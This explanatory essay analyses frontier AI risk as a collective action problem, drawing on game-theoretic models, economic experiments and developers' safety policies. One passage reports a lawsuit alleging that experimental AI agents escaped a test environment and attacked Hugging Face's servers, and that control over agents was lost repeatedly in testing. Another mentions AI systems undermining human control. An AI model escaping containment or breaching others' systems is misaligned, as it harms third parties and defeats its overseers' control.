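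Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in a 2025 model that cooperation was stable when the expected harm from catastrophe exceeded the advantage of being first. Tan acknowledges this result but argues that the model describes the choice before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, each side assumes the other will accelerate. The disagreement is therefore about what developers believe their rivals would do if they themselves stopped, which neither model can settle.

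A player's belief that it is safer than its rival can make the race worse. Suppose a player puts its own chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 85%. Leading is then worth an extra 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 to that player, because it prevents the rival from deploying a more dangerous system. This extra value grows with the size of the catastrophe, so a worse catastrophe speeds up the race. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who cannot all be right that their own company is the safest.

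Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to race. In the example, the suicide region disappears once the follower receives about 48% of the prize. Several companies now sell competing frontier models, so the current market is some way from winner-takes-all, but Tan applies that assumption to a future system powerful enough to give its owner lasting dominance.

### Free drivers and honest mistakes

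One actor can also impose a harm on everyone without being in a race. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, gives the example of cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, which might cost only about $8 billion a year. Any country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone. Weitzman calls a country that does this a "free driver", as opposed to the free-riders who leave emissions cuts to others.

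Suppose five countries would like the planet to be cooler by 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1°C. If nobody stops it, the country that wants the most cooling will cool the planet by 1°C, and the other four will get more cooling than they want. This happens only if the action is cheap enough that cost is no obstacle and the other countries can't reverse it.

Weitzman proposes that countries vote on the amount of cooling, with three-quarters of the votes required to increase it and only a quarter to reduce it. The five countries would settle on 0.2°C, since four of them want at least that much and only three want more. The thresholds differ because the plan treats too much cooling as three times as bad as too little. Weitzman calls the plan naive, because states rarely accept binding votes.

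Training a frontier model doesn't fit this description, because it is far too expensive for most countries and companies. Publishing the weights of a finished model fits much better, because the developer has already paid for the training, copies cost almost nothing and nobody can recall them. The free driver is the developer most eager to release weights. Anybody who can afford the chips to run the model can then decide how to use it.

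A vote like Weitzman's would work less well for model weights than for cooling, because it could stop a release, but a later vote to reduce access would achieve nothing. Weitzman also hoped that free drivers would be easier to govern than emissions, because countries would not have to divide up an expensive sacrifice. But a developer that withholds a model may give up a great deal of influence and revenue.

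Free drivers want different things, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a group can run into similar trouble when all its members want only the common good. Each member independently estimates whether an action would do more good than harm, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful and each of N members has a chance p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

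P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose publishing a certain model would be harmful, and each developer able to publish it has a 16% chance of thinking otherwise. With one such developer, the chance of publication is 16%. With four it is 50%, and with ten it is 82%, although none of them is selfish or unusually careless. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be more optimistic when more developers make estimates.

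These figures assume independent errors. Developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their mistakes probably overlap, which would bring the 82% down. The model also leaves out developers' financial stakes, which probably push their estimates up. The curse matters most for decisions that many people can take alone, such as publishing a dangerous method, and least for training runs that only a few companies can afford.

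Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They could talk to the others first or demand a larger expected benefit. The reverse problem arises when any one member can block something useful, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Similarly, a rule that required every developer's consent before anyone shared a safety tool would let any one developer block the sharing.

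*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the principle, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. That is a serious objection to applying the principle to new ideas in general, but it has less force for catastrophic risks, because past unilateral mistakes were survivable. Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland, but the rest of the world could learn from the mistake.

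### Making the source pay

Liability makes whoever causes a harm pay for it, so it suits a shared bad better than a public good. A court can identify the company whose system caused an accident, but it could hardly hear a case against everyone who failed to contribute to safety. If the developer in the earlier example had to pay for the whole $10 trillion loss, its expected cost of $100 billion would exceed its $20 billion gain, and it would stop.

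No company could pay that much. If the developer has $500 billion in assets, it can lose no more than that. A 1% chance of catastrophe therefore costs it at most $5 billion on average, and it still proceeds. It would need $2 trillion in assets before liability could deter it. Trout lists this problem, which lawyers call being judgment-proof, among the main reasons companies take too little care.

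Friedman's 2025 proposal, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, would have the other frontier developers cover whatever the responsible company cannot pay. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, estimated from figures such as its computing power and revenue. The scheme copies the associations through which American insurers cover the claims of an insurer that fails. Friedman notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any one developer could pay.

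Suppose there are five developers with $500 billion each. Together they could pay $2.5 trillion, a quarter of the loss. The developer planning the risky step still has only $500 billion to lose, so its incentives do not directly change. But each of the other four now faces an expected loss of $5 billion, or $20 billion in total. They could afford to pay the developer the $15 billion that would persuade it to stop, and they have a reason to inspect its work and share safety methods with it.

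Each of the four companies would prefer the other three to pay, so the scheme creates a new public-good problem, though one that would be easier to solve among four companies than among billions of people. A greater weakness is that the formula for riskiness relies on computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size better than its carelessness.

Trout favours compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophic losses, ideally through a mutual insurer that developers own together. The insurer could refuse cover to a developer that ignored its safety rules, so it could influence behaviour before an accident. Trout doesn't expect the market to create such an insurer unless governments require it.

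A California lawsuit gives an idea of what liability can do when the source of a harm is known. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI should have foreseen it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

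Bonta argues that computer users should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which treats the risk as a shared bad for which the developer should pay. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That reply would be stronger if the harm came from many developers' combined risks, as air pollution comes from many factories, but OpenAI does not dispute that its own agents carried out this attack.

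A company can always afford to hand over what it gained, even when it could never pay for the damage. But the penalty is weak if a court takes the profit only after something goes wrong. If the chance of that is 1%, a developer with a $20 billion gain loses only $200 million on average. Lawsuits over small incidents may be a stronger deterrent, because small incidents are far more common than catastrophes and can result from the same careless practices.

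After a catastrophe that ended civilisation, there would be no court to collect damages. Tan calculates that closing the suicide region would take a liability of twice one player's loss from the catastrophe. That figure leaves out everyone except the two players, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay even that. Tan suggests requiring developers to deposit money before they deploy a system. A developer that deployed without independent safety certification would lose the deposit even if nothing went wrong.

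To outweigh a $20 billion gain, a penalty that a developer has only a 1% chance of paying must exceed $2 trillion, but a deposit that it is certain to lose need only exceed $20 billion. The deposit would work only if the certifiers could tell a safe system from an unsafe one, and it would not stop a developer that expected to win lasting dominance over its rivals.

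## What laboratory experiments show about each kind of problem

For decades, economists have had volunteers, mostly students, play simplified public-good, common-pool and weakest-link games for small sums of money, changing one feature at a time. These experiments help show which features of frontier AI make cooperation between developers easier or harder.

### Talk and fines in a common-pool game

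Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), tested whether people sharing a common-pool resource could limit their use of it without an outside authority. In groups of eight, each player divided tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared resource whose yield rose and then fell with use, as in the fishing example. When each player had 25 tokens, the group did best by putting a combined 36 into the resource. Self-interested players would put in 64 and collect about 40% of the most the group could earn from the resource beyond what the same tokens would earn in the safe investment.

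Groups that could not communicate did even worse, collecting 21%. In other treatments, players could talk, pay a small fee to fine one another, or do both.

| What players could do | Share of the possible surplus | Share left after fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither talk nor fine** | 21% | 21% |
| **Talk once** | 55% | 55% |
| **Talk repeatedly** | 73% | 73% |
| **Fine one another without talking** | 37% | 9% |
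| **Talk once and fine one another** | 85% | 67% |
| **Talk once and choose to adopt fines** | 93% | 90% |

A single conversation more than doubled the surplus, even though nobody could enforce the promises made in it. Fines without conversation left players worse off than no fines, because they spent so much on punishing one another. Fines helped most in groups that had chosen them, although those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with. Groups that could have adopted fines but decided against it collected 56% of the possible surplus.

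A later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that fines raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not players could also talk. The two studies had different results on whether fines improve on an agreement, but in both, talking helped more than fines did. AI developers would probably do better to agree on how much risk is too much before any of them tries to punish a rival for exceeding it.

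### What rivalry changes

In the fishing example, three fishers share the catch according to their days at sea, and self-interest leads them to fish for nine days in total when six would be best. If they instead split the catch equally, however much each fished, six days is still best, but self-interest leads them to fish for only five. The sixth day would bring in two more crates, but the fisher who did the work would get only two-thirds of a crate and give up a day's pay on land, which is worth one crate.

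Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud compared a public-good game and a common-pool game that differed in this way, and they report that players clearly noticed the difference. The two games had the same best outcome but different predictions for how self-interested players would behave. In both games, groups began fairly close to the best outcome and then drifted towards the self-interested prediction for their game.

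A planner who mistook one game for the other would therefore steer people the wrong way, for example by limiting days at sea when they were already fishing too little. The mistake would be hard to notice in the early rounds, because groups start out cooperative in both games.

### The same payoffs described as a harm

In 1995, the economist James Andreoni had groups of five play a public-good game for ten rounds under one of two descriptions. Some players read that putting a token in the group account would benefit everyone else, while others read that keeping it would cost everyone else the same amount. The payoffs were identical. Players contributed about 34% of their tokens under the first description and 16% under the second. Andreoni suggested that the warm glow of helping people is stronger than the discomfort of harming them.

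Experiments give conflicting evidence on whether calling AI risk a shared bad would make developers less careful. In a 1986 study by Marilynn Brewer and Roderick Kramer, people left more in a common resource than they contributed to an equivalent public good, which suggests it would not. Framing can evidently change behaviour, but the direction of the change seems to depend on details of the game. The wording probably affects a developer's staff less than it affects students in an experiment, because the staff know their business far better than the students know two unfamiliar accounts.

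### When the lowest effort decides

The standard experiment on weakest-link goods comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Seven groups of 14 to 16 students played for ten rounds without talking. In each round, every student chose a whole number from 1 to 7 and earned, in cents,

60 + 20 × (lowest number anyone chose) − 10 × (own number)

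Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. Everyone therefore wanted the group to reach 7, but choosing 7 was risky because a student who did so earned only 10 cents if somebody else chose 1.

In the first round, 31% of the students chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. By the fourth round, the lowest choice in every group was 1, and it stayed there. Students did much better in pairs. When they kept the same partner, 12 of 14 pairs settled at 7, but when they changed partners every round, they did not settle on any number.

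The eight or so frontier developers fall between these two cases. They are also fixed partners, because the same companies face one another year after year. Both facts favour coordination on the goods for which the minimum rule holds, such as guarding the weights of dangerous models. But the advantage of small numbers disappears quickly as groups grow. In later experiments where players could not communicate, many groups of three and most groups of six also fell to the lowest level.

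Experimenters have built large groups that coordinate well. They started with a small group and added a few players at a time. This works only if the newcomers can see how the group has behaved. A new AI company can read its rivals' published safety policies, but it has more trouble finding out whether those rivals followed them.

Larger groups struggle to cooperate partly because each player has to guess what more people will do. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, varied the number of players in repeated games and found that a model based on this uncertainty could predict when players would cooperate without an explicit agreement. The model didn't predict the outcome when players had an explicit way to coordinate. Having few developers may therefore matter most when they can't easily talk to one another, for example because they are in rival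 countries.

### A known threshold and an unknown one

Other experiments add the risk of a catastrophe. In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and co-authors gave the members of six-person groups €40 each and asked each group to raise €120 over ten rounds, with each player paying €0, €2 or €4 a round. If a group fell short, its members lost everything they had left with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment. About half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and almost none did at the lower risks.

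A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps an average of €4 at a 90% risk of loss, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. At a 10% risk, the groups that failed to reach the target were better off on average than if they had paid for it. A developer that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% might reason the same way if it counted only the company's value as its loss. This reasoning fails if the developer also counts the lives of its staff, because players in the laboratory could lose only the money in the game.

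Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when nobody knows where the threshold is. They divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, both non-binding, and then chose once how many chips to buy.

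| What players knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average proposed total | Average number bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold of 150 chips, loss of €15** | 8 of 10 | 152 | 151 |
| **Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20** | 10 of 10 | 149 | 156 |
| **Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15** | 0 of 10 | 166 | 77 |
| **Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20** | 0 of 10 | 167 | 80 |

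Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold made it collapse. When players knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but at least three-quarters bought fewer than they had pledged when they knew only its range.

The payoffs explain most of this. When the threshold is known to be 150 chips, a player whose nine partners each buy 15 can prevent a €15 loss by spending €6 on another 15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The buyer gains 15 cents from that reduction, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays, but the chip costs €1. The group as a whole gains €2 from the chip, so the players face an ordinary public-good game, in which each is tempted to let others pay.

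A narrower range makes each chip more valuable. If the range is R chips wide, an expensive chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which is more than its price only if R is below about 16. The results of a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg fit this calculation closely. Four of ten groups avoided the loss when the range was 10 chips wide, and none did when it was 20, 30 or 100 (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*).

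### Later tests of the threshold result

Hurlstone and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the 2008 one, but added proposals and pledges. Forty groups of six played for ten rounds. Each player started with 40 Australian dollars, and members of a group that missed the contribution threshold lost 90% of what they had left. Groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss when they knew the threshold was $120, and a 42% chance when it could be anywhere between $0 and $240. An earlier study with the same two treatments found chances of 100% and about 42%.

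Most of the drop was not due to a failure to cooperate. Groups facing the unknown threshold contributed $101 on average, only 15% less than the other groups' $119. Had they also contributed $119, their chance of avoiding the loss would still have been only about 50%, because the threshold was above $120 half the time. The best total for such a group was about $107, close to what these groups contributed on average. An unknown threshold did not stop people from cooperating when they played repeated rounds and could see what the others were paying.

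Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range of amounts they might need to raise to avoid the loss. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 made no difference. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance of avoiding the loss to 61%, though with just ten groups that could be luck. Only two of the ten raised the full $132, even though that would have made a group safe for an extra $2 per member.

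The result also depends on the aggregation rule. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, which first appeared as *All It Takes Is One* (2021), Carlsson, Ek and Lange had 580 students play in groups of ten, with a €15 loss as before. Some groups played under a sum rule, where the total had to reach the threshold, and others under a minimum rule, where every player had to reach a tenth of it. Theory suggested that a wide range of possible thresholds would ruin cooperation under the sum rule but not necessarily under the minimum rule, because there any one player's contribution can decide the outcome.

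The students did the opposite. Under the minimum rule, groups that knew the threshold usually reached it, and groups that didn't know it almost never did. This is probably because each player has to guess both where the threshold is and how cautious the other nine will be, and one low guess is enough for the group to fail. Under the sum rule, uncertainty about the threshold made no significant difference.

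The second result contradicts Barrett and Dannenberg. Carlsson and colleagues point out that their players mostly kept their pledges, and that the earlier experiment had five practice rounds in which players could learn how others behaved. They can't say which difference mattered. Pledges helped under both rules, but most under the minimum rule.

### Whether this applies to AI safety policies

Mengesha warns, based on Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, that disagreement over acceptable risk could undermine cooperation between AI developers. Mengesha adds that developers can't see how others intend to respond, a problem the proposed registry of emergency plans is meant to fix.

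Mengesha overstates the evidence by writing that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. The follow-up varied only the location, and in the 2012 experiment, all ten groups that knew where the threshold was but not how large the loss would be avoided the loss. People disagree about both how bad an AI catastrophe would be and what would cause one, and the experiments suggest that disagreement about how bad it would be does less harm to cooperation.

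Mengesha also attributes the collapse to each player's doubts about what the others will do, but those doubts were not the main problem in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. Even a player who knew what the other nine would buy would have been better off not buying an expensive chip. A registry that shows developers one another's plans would relieve the doubts but would not make it worthwhile for anyone to pay for precautions. The bond that participants would forfeit if they failed to act comes closer to what is needed, because it makes breaking a pledge expensive. The study by Carlsson and colleagues supports the registry better than the experiment Mengesha cites, because pledges alone helped its groups reach the threshold.

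"Threshold" also means different things in the laboratory and in AI policy. In the experiments, a spinning wheel or a computer set the threshold, and nobody could negotiate it. In AI policy, a threshold is a limit on acceptable risk that people choose, so governments could state it as precisely as they liked. It would give developers something to coordinate on, but crossing it would not itself cause a catastrophe, so somebody would have to enforce it. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about the climate, and recommend trade restrictions rather than relying on fear of the threshold.

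Some AI risks may have no hidden threshold. When developers' risks of losing control are independent, every precaution lowers the total risk a little, much as each chip did when the range was wide. Mengesha would then be right to expect too little precaution, but the cause would be ordinary free-riding, not an unknown threshold. Mengesha's argument is stronger for the security of model weights, where the minimum rule fits better. Companies that don't know how good a thief is have to guess how much security is enough, and the most optimistic guess determines how safe the weights are.

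Better forecasting is unlikely to solve the problem. In both sets of experiments, players needed to know the threshold to within about 10% for the information to help much. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are far less precise than that.

The size of the loss could matter more than the precision of the forecast. If missing the threshold had cost each of Barrett and Dannenberg's players €100 instead of €15, an expensive chip would have been worth €1.05 to its buyer even with the widest range, and buying it would have been in the player's own interest. A developer that believed a catastrophe would destroy everything it valued might take precautions whatever the others did, but one that expected to bear 1% of the loss would be in much the same position as the players in the experiment.

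### How developers differ from the players

The sums at stake in these experiments were small. Hurlstone and colleagues paid players an average of about $20, including a $10 attendance fee. A company that delays a model by six months may give up billions of dollars, so the experiments probably exaggerate how willing developers would be to pay for safety out of goodwill. The players were also mostly students acting for themselves, whereas an AI company's managers answer to shareholders.

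In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of acting for others by having groups elect representatives to play for them. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who held back their own contributions and left fairer players to make up the shortfall. The target could still be met, but at the expense of whoever cared most about meeting it. Boards that choose chief executives for their commercial results might produce a similar pattern.

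Most of the experiments gave every player the same resources, but developers are far from equal. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, varied players' endowments and productivity across 16 treatments with more than 1,600 participants. When the benefit rose steadily with contributions, groups did best if the more productive players also had more to give. When the benefit depended on reaching a threshold, unequal endowments reduced the group's earnings, apparently because players disagreed about what share was fair. So unequal developers may find it easier to reduce a risk that falls steadily with effort than to agree on how to divide the work of meeting a fixed target.

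Talk can help here too. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a threshold experiment with three rich and three poor players in each group. Without pledges, the rich players kept contributing much less than the poor ones. When players could make pledges, the rich signalled that they would make up for their earlier low contributions, and groups avoided the catastrophe far more often. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 2008 game with starting sums from €20 to €60, found that the poorer players carried more than their share of the effort.

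Players in many of these experiments could learn from earlier rounds, and a group that failed lost only some money. Developers can learn from small incidents in a similar way, but not from a catastrophe that leaves no chance to try again. Practice also doesn't always help. The large groups in Van Huyck and colleagues' experiment started out fairly ambitious and became less so as they learned about one another.

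The threshold games leave out what may be the most important feature of frontier AI, which is that developers earn money and influence from the activity that creates the danger, so they give up more by holding back the further ahead they get. In the games, everyone loses from a catastrophe, and the only gain from running the risk is the money saved on prevention.

In a 1992 experiment by James Walker and Roy Gardner, groups of eight drew money from a shared resource, and the more they took, the more likely they were to destroy it for good. The players could not talk to one another. They would have earned far more by holding back, but most groups destroyed the resource quickly.

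## What each classification implies for a developer that holds back alone

If one of the eight players in Walker and Gardner's experiment had not used the shared resource, the other seven could still have destroyed it. Frontier developers make a similar argument in their safety policies about slowing down alone. Whether they are right depends on how developers' risks combine and on how rivals react when one developer stops.

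### What the companies' policies assume

Google is the most open about its classification. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the safety and security of frontier models as "a global public good" and adds that some precautions protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This second claim is about how efforts combine, and amounts to the weakest-link rule. Calling safety a public good only describes who benefits, and many public goods don't follow the weakest-link rule, so Google needs a separate argument for it.

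The argument is good for the security of model weights, since a thief can take the worst-guarded of several equally capable models. It is weaker for loss of control. Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) states that dealing with AI systems that deliberately undermine human control requires safeguards on every system with critical capabilities. Removing the danger altogether does require that, but a developer that makes its own system safer lowers the total risk even if no other developer does the same.

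In version 2.0, Google also reserved the right to do less if others did, saying that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Version 3.1 omits that sentence, but Google can still take rivals into account when it assesses each release. If similar public models have few safeguards, Google may judge that its own release adds little risk. It may also accept a lower level of security than it recommends if that matches the protection of comparable models.

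Anterola and colleagues find the same dependence on others in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which uses marginal risk. A company that judges itself by the risk it adds to what others already create will see little point in pausing alone.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause if it could not keep the risks from its models acceptably low. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, but it only recommends security that could stop a hostile state from stealing model weights.

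Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) also justified the change by saying that a company acting alone may be unable to build some of the safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. This obstacle is real, but it has little to do with competition, and a company that cannot build a safeguard can still decline to train the model that needs it.

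### One developer in five

If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total annual risk is 4.9%. Suppose one of them pauses and its own risk falls to zero.

| What the other four do | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Carry on at 1% each | 3.9% |
| Rise to 1.25% each | 4.9% |
| Rise to 1.5% each | 5.9% |
| Fall to 0.8% each | 3.2% |

The pause makes the world safer unless the other four developers respond by raising their risk above about 1.25% each, an increase of a quarter. The more developers there are, the smaller the increase needed to cancel the gain. With only two developers, the rival would have to roughly double its risk, while with ten, the other nine would each have to raise theirs by a ninth.

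These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of a pause, because a company that stops training new models usually leaves its old ones in use. If the old models account for half of its risk, the total risk falls only to 4.4%, and the other four companies can cancel that reduction if each raises its own risk from 1% to about 1.12%.

The result also depends on who pauses. In the earlier example, four careful developers each pose a 0.1% risk and a careless one poses 5%.

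| Who pauses | Total before | Total after, if nobody reacts | Reaction that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One careful developer** | 5.4% | 5.3% | The careless developer goes from 5% to 5.1% |
| **The careless developer** | 5.4% | 0.4% | Each careful developer goes from 0.1% to 1.4% |

The case against pausing alone is therefore strongest for the safest developer and very weak for the most dangerous one. The heads of several companies have each suggested that their own is the safest, so some of them will find the argument convincing even though it doesn't fit their company.

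### What each classification predicts

The calculation doesn't specify how the rivals will react. Each of the simple games from earlier sections predicts a reaction, assuming the rivals care only about their own payoffs.

| Classification | What happens when one developer stops |
|---|---|
| **Shared bad, or public good that adds up** | The total falls by that developer's share, and rivals have no reason to change |
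| **Common-pool resource** | Rivals take up part of what it left |
| **Risk budget with an enforced ceiling** | Rivals may take up all of what it left |
| **Weakest-link good** | Nothing changes if the remaining developers are equally unsafe |
| **Mutual restraint in a race** | The pace falls only if that developer was setting it |

In the public-good game, one player's generosity doesn't affect anyone else's best choice, but when one fisher holds back, the others fish more. In the example with three fishers, each spends three days at sea. If one stays ashore for good, the other two do best by fishing four days each. The total falls only from nine days to eight, because their extra fishing offsets two of the three days the first fisher gave up.

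Under a risk budget, one developer's restraint could fail to reduce total risk at all. If a regulator capped total risk and let developers use one another's unspent shares, a company that paused would leave its share to the others. That company would do better to ask the regulator to cancel its share.

Under a strict weakest-link rule, a pause by one of five equal developers achieves nothing directly, because the other four are no safer than before. The pause helps only if all four respond by becoming more careful, and if even one becomes less careful, everyone is worse off. Anthropic's argument fits this case well, but it does not fit independent risks of losing control, where the same pause removes about a fifth of the total risk.

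The term "collective action problem" applies to all of these cases, so it is not enough to decide whether a developer should pause. A company that relies on the term has to say which risk it means and how it expects its rivals to behave.

### How rivals might react

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The statement says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. This is good evidence of why companies don't pause, but weaker evidence that rivals would become more dangerous if one did, since companies already racing as hard as they can have little room to speed up. Rivals could still gain the pausing company's customers and staff, and use the extra revenue to buy more chips.

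One developer's restraint could also make its rivals more careful or slow them down. In most versions of the racing models, each remaining team takes more precautions when a competitor drops out, because it no longer has to cut as many corners to win. A leader that slows down also leaves less for others to copy. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that slower American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

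Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on rivals' reactions to defend the company's decision to build frontier models at all. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices pressure the others to match them. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

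There is some evidence for this. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and other companies followed. But a pause is harder to copy than a policy document. The same essay also contains an argument for slowing down. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, a developer that lost its lead by pausing would keep some of its influence and relieve some of the pressure on everyone else.

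Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses both concessions to criticize Anthropic's strategy. The strategy draws rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and Mowshowitz considers that a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

Anthropic's warning about lost safety research is harder to assess because nobody has measured how much one company's research lowers the risk from other developers. In the example with five equal developers, a pause backfires if losing the pausing company's research raises the risk from each of the others above 1.25%. For that to happen, the research would have to be keeping their risk about a fifth lower than it would otherwise be, which is possible if they use the company's methods.

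A paused company could also keep studying the models it already has. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Amodei thinks that spending another year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. On that view, safety researchers would still have plenty to study during a pause, but the company might run out of money for their work if customers left.

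### Was the old promise worth keeping?

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund assess the February change for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Their first reaction was rather negative. The old promise made it embarrassing for Anthropic to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have credibly signalled that the company thought the danger serious, which might have moved governments to act. They doubt that admitting to an unacceptable risk in a published report would have the same effect.

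Williams and Freund viewed Anthropic's new policy more favourably after studying it more closely. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old policy already contained an exception. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think that keeping the promise to pause and then using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer the company to be open about what it will not do alone.

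Anthropic's new policy leaves its safeguards weaker than the old one did when the company doesn't know how its rivals are behaving. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker commitments and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two rules could lead to the same safeguards, but a company can seldom see what its rivals are doing.

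Williams and Freund also see a risk that other companies will cite Anthropic to justify weakening their own promises, without copying the reports and public goals that Anthropic introduced when it changed its policy. Anthropic fears a similarly bad reaction to a pause. Williams and Freund add that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers pointed to the dropped promise. The charge of racing can hold even if a pause by Anthropic wouldn't be enough to make the world safe. If Anthropic is among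 the companies setting the pace, its speed affects how fast the others feel they must go. But the charge doesn't refute Anthropic's claim that a more careless company would take its place, which could be true even if Anthropic is itself too careless.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

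| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| **It has a clear lead in building such a model** | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| **All competitors with such models have strong safeguards** | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| **One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost** | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

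The first commitment treats a lead as time a company can use for safety. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it could delay for up to about three months without letting anyone overtake it. The second commitment resembles the matching strategy in the weakest-link game.

The second commitment could also easily fail to apply, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are four, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting such evidence about each, it would have evidence about all four only 41% of the time, even if all four were careful. In September, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's. This could help, and Anthropic committed to doing it on its own. But evaluators at Anthropic can reveal only what Anthropic is doing, so the second commitment depends on competitors admitting evaluators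 too.

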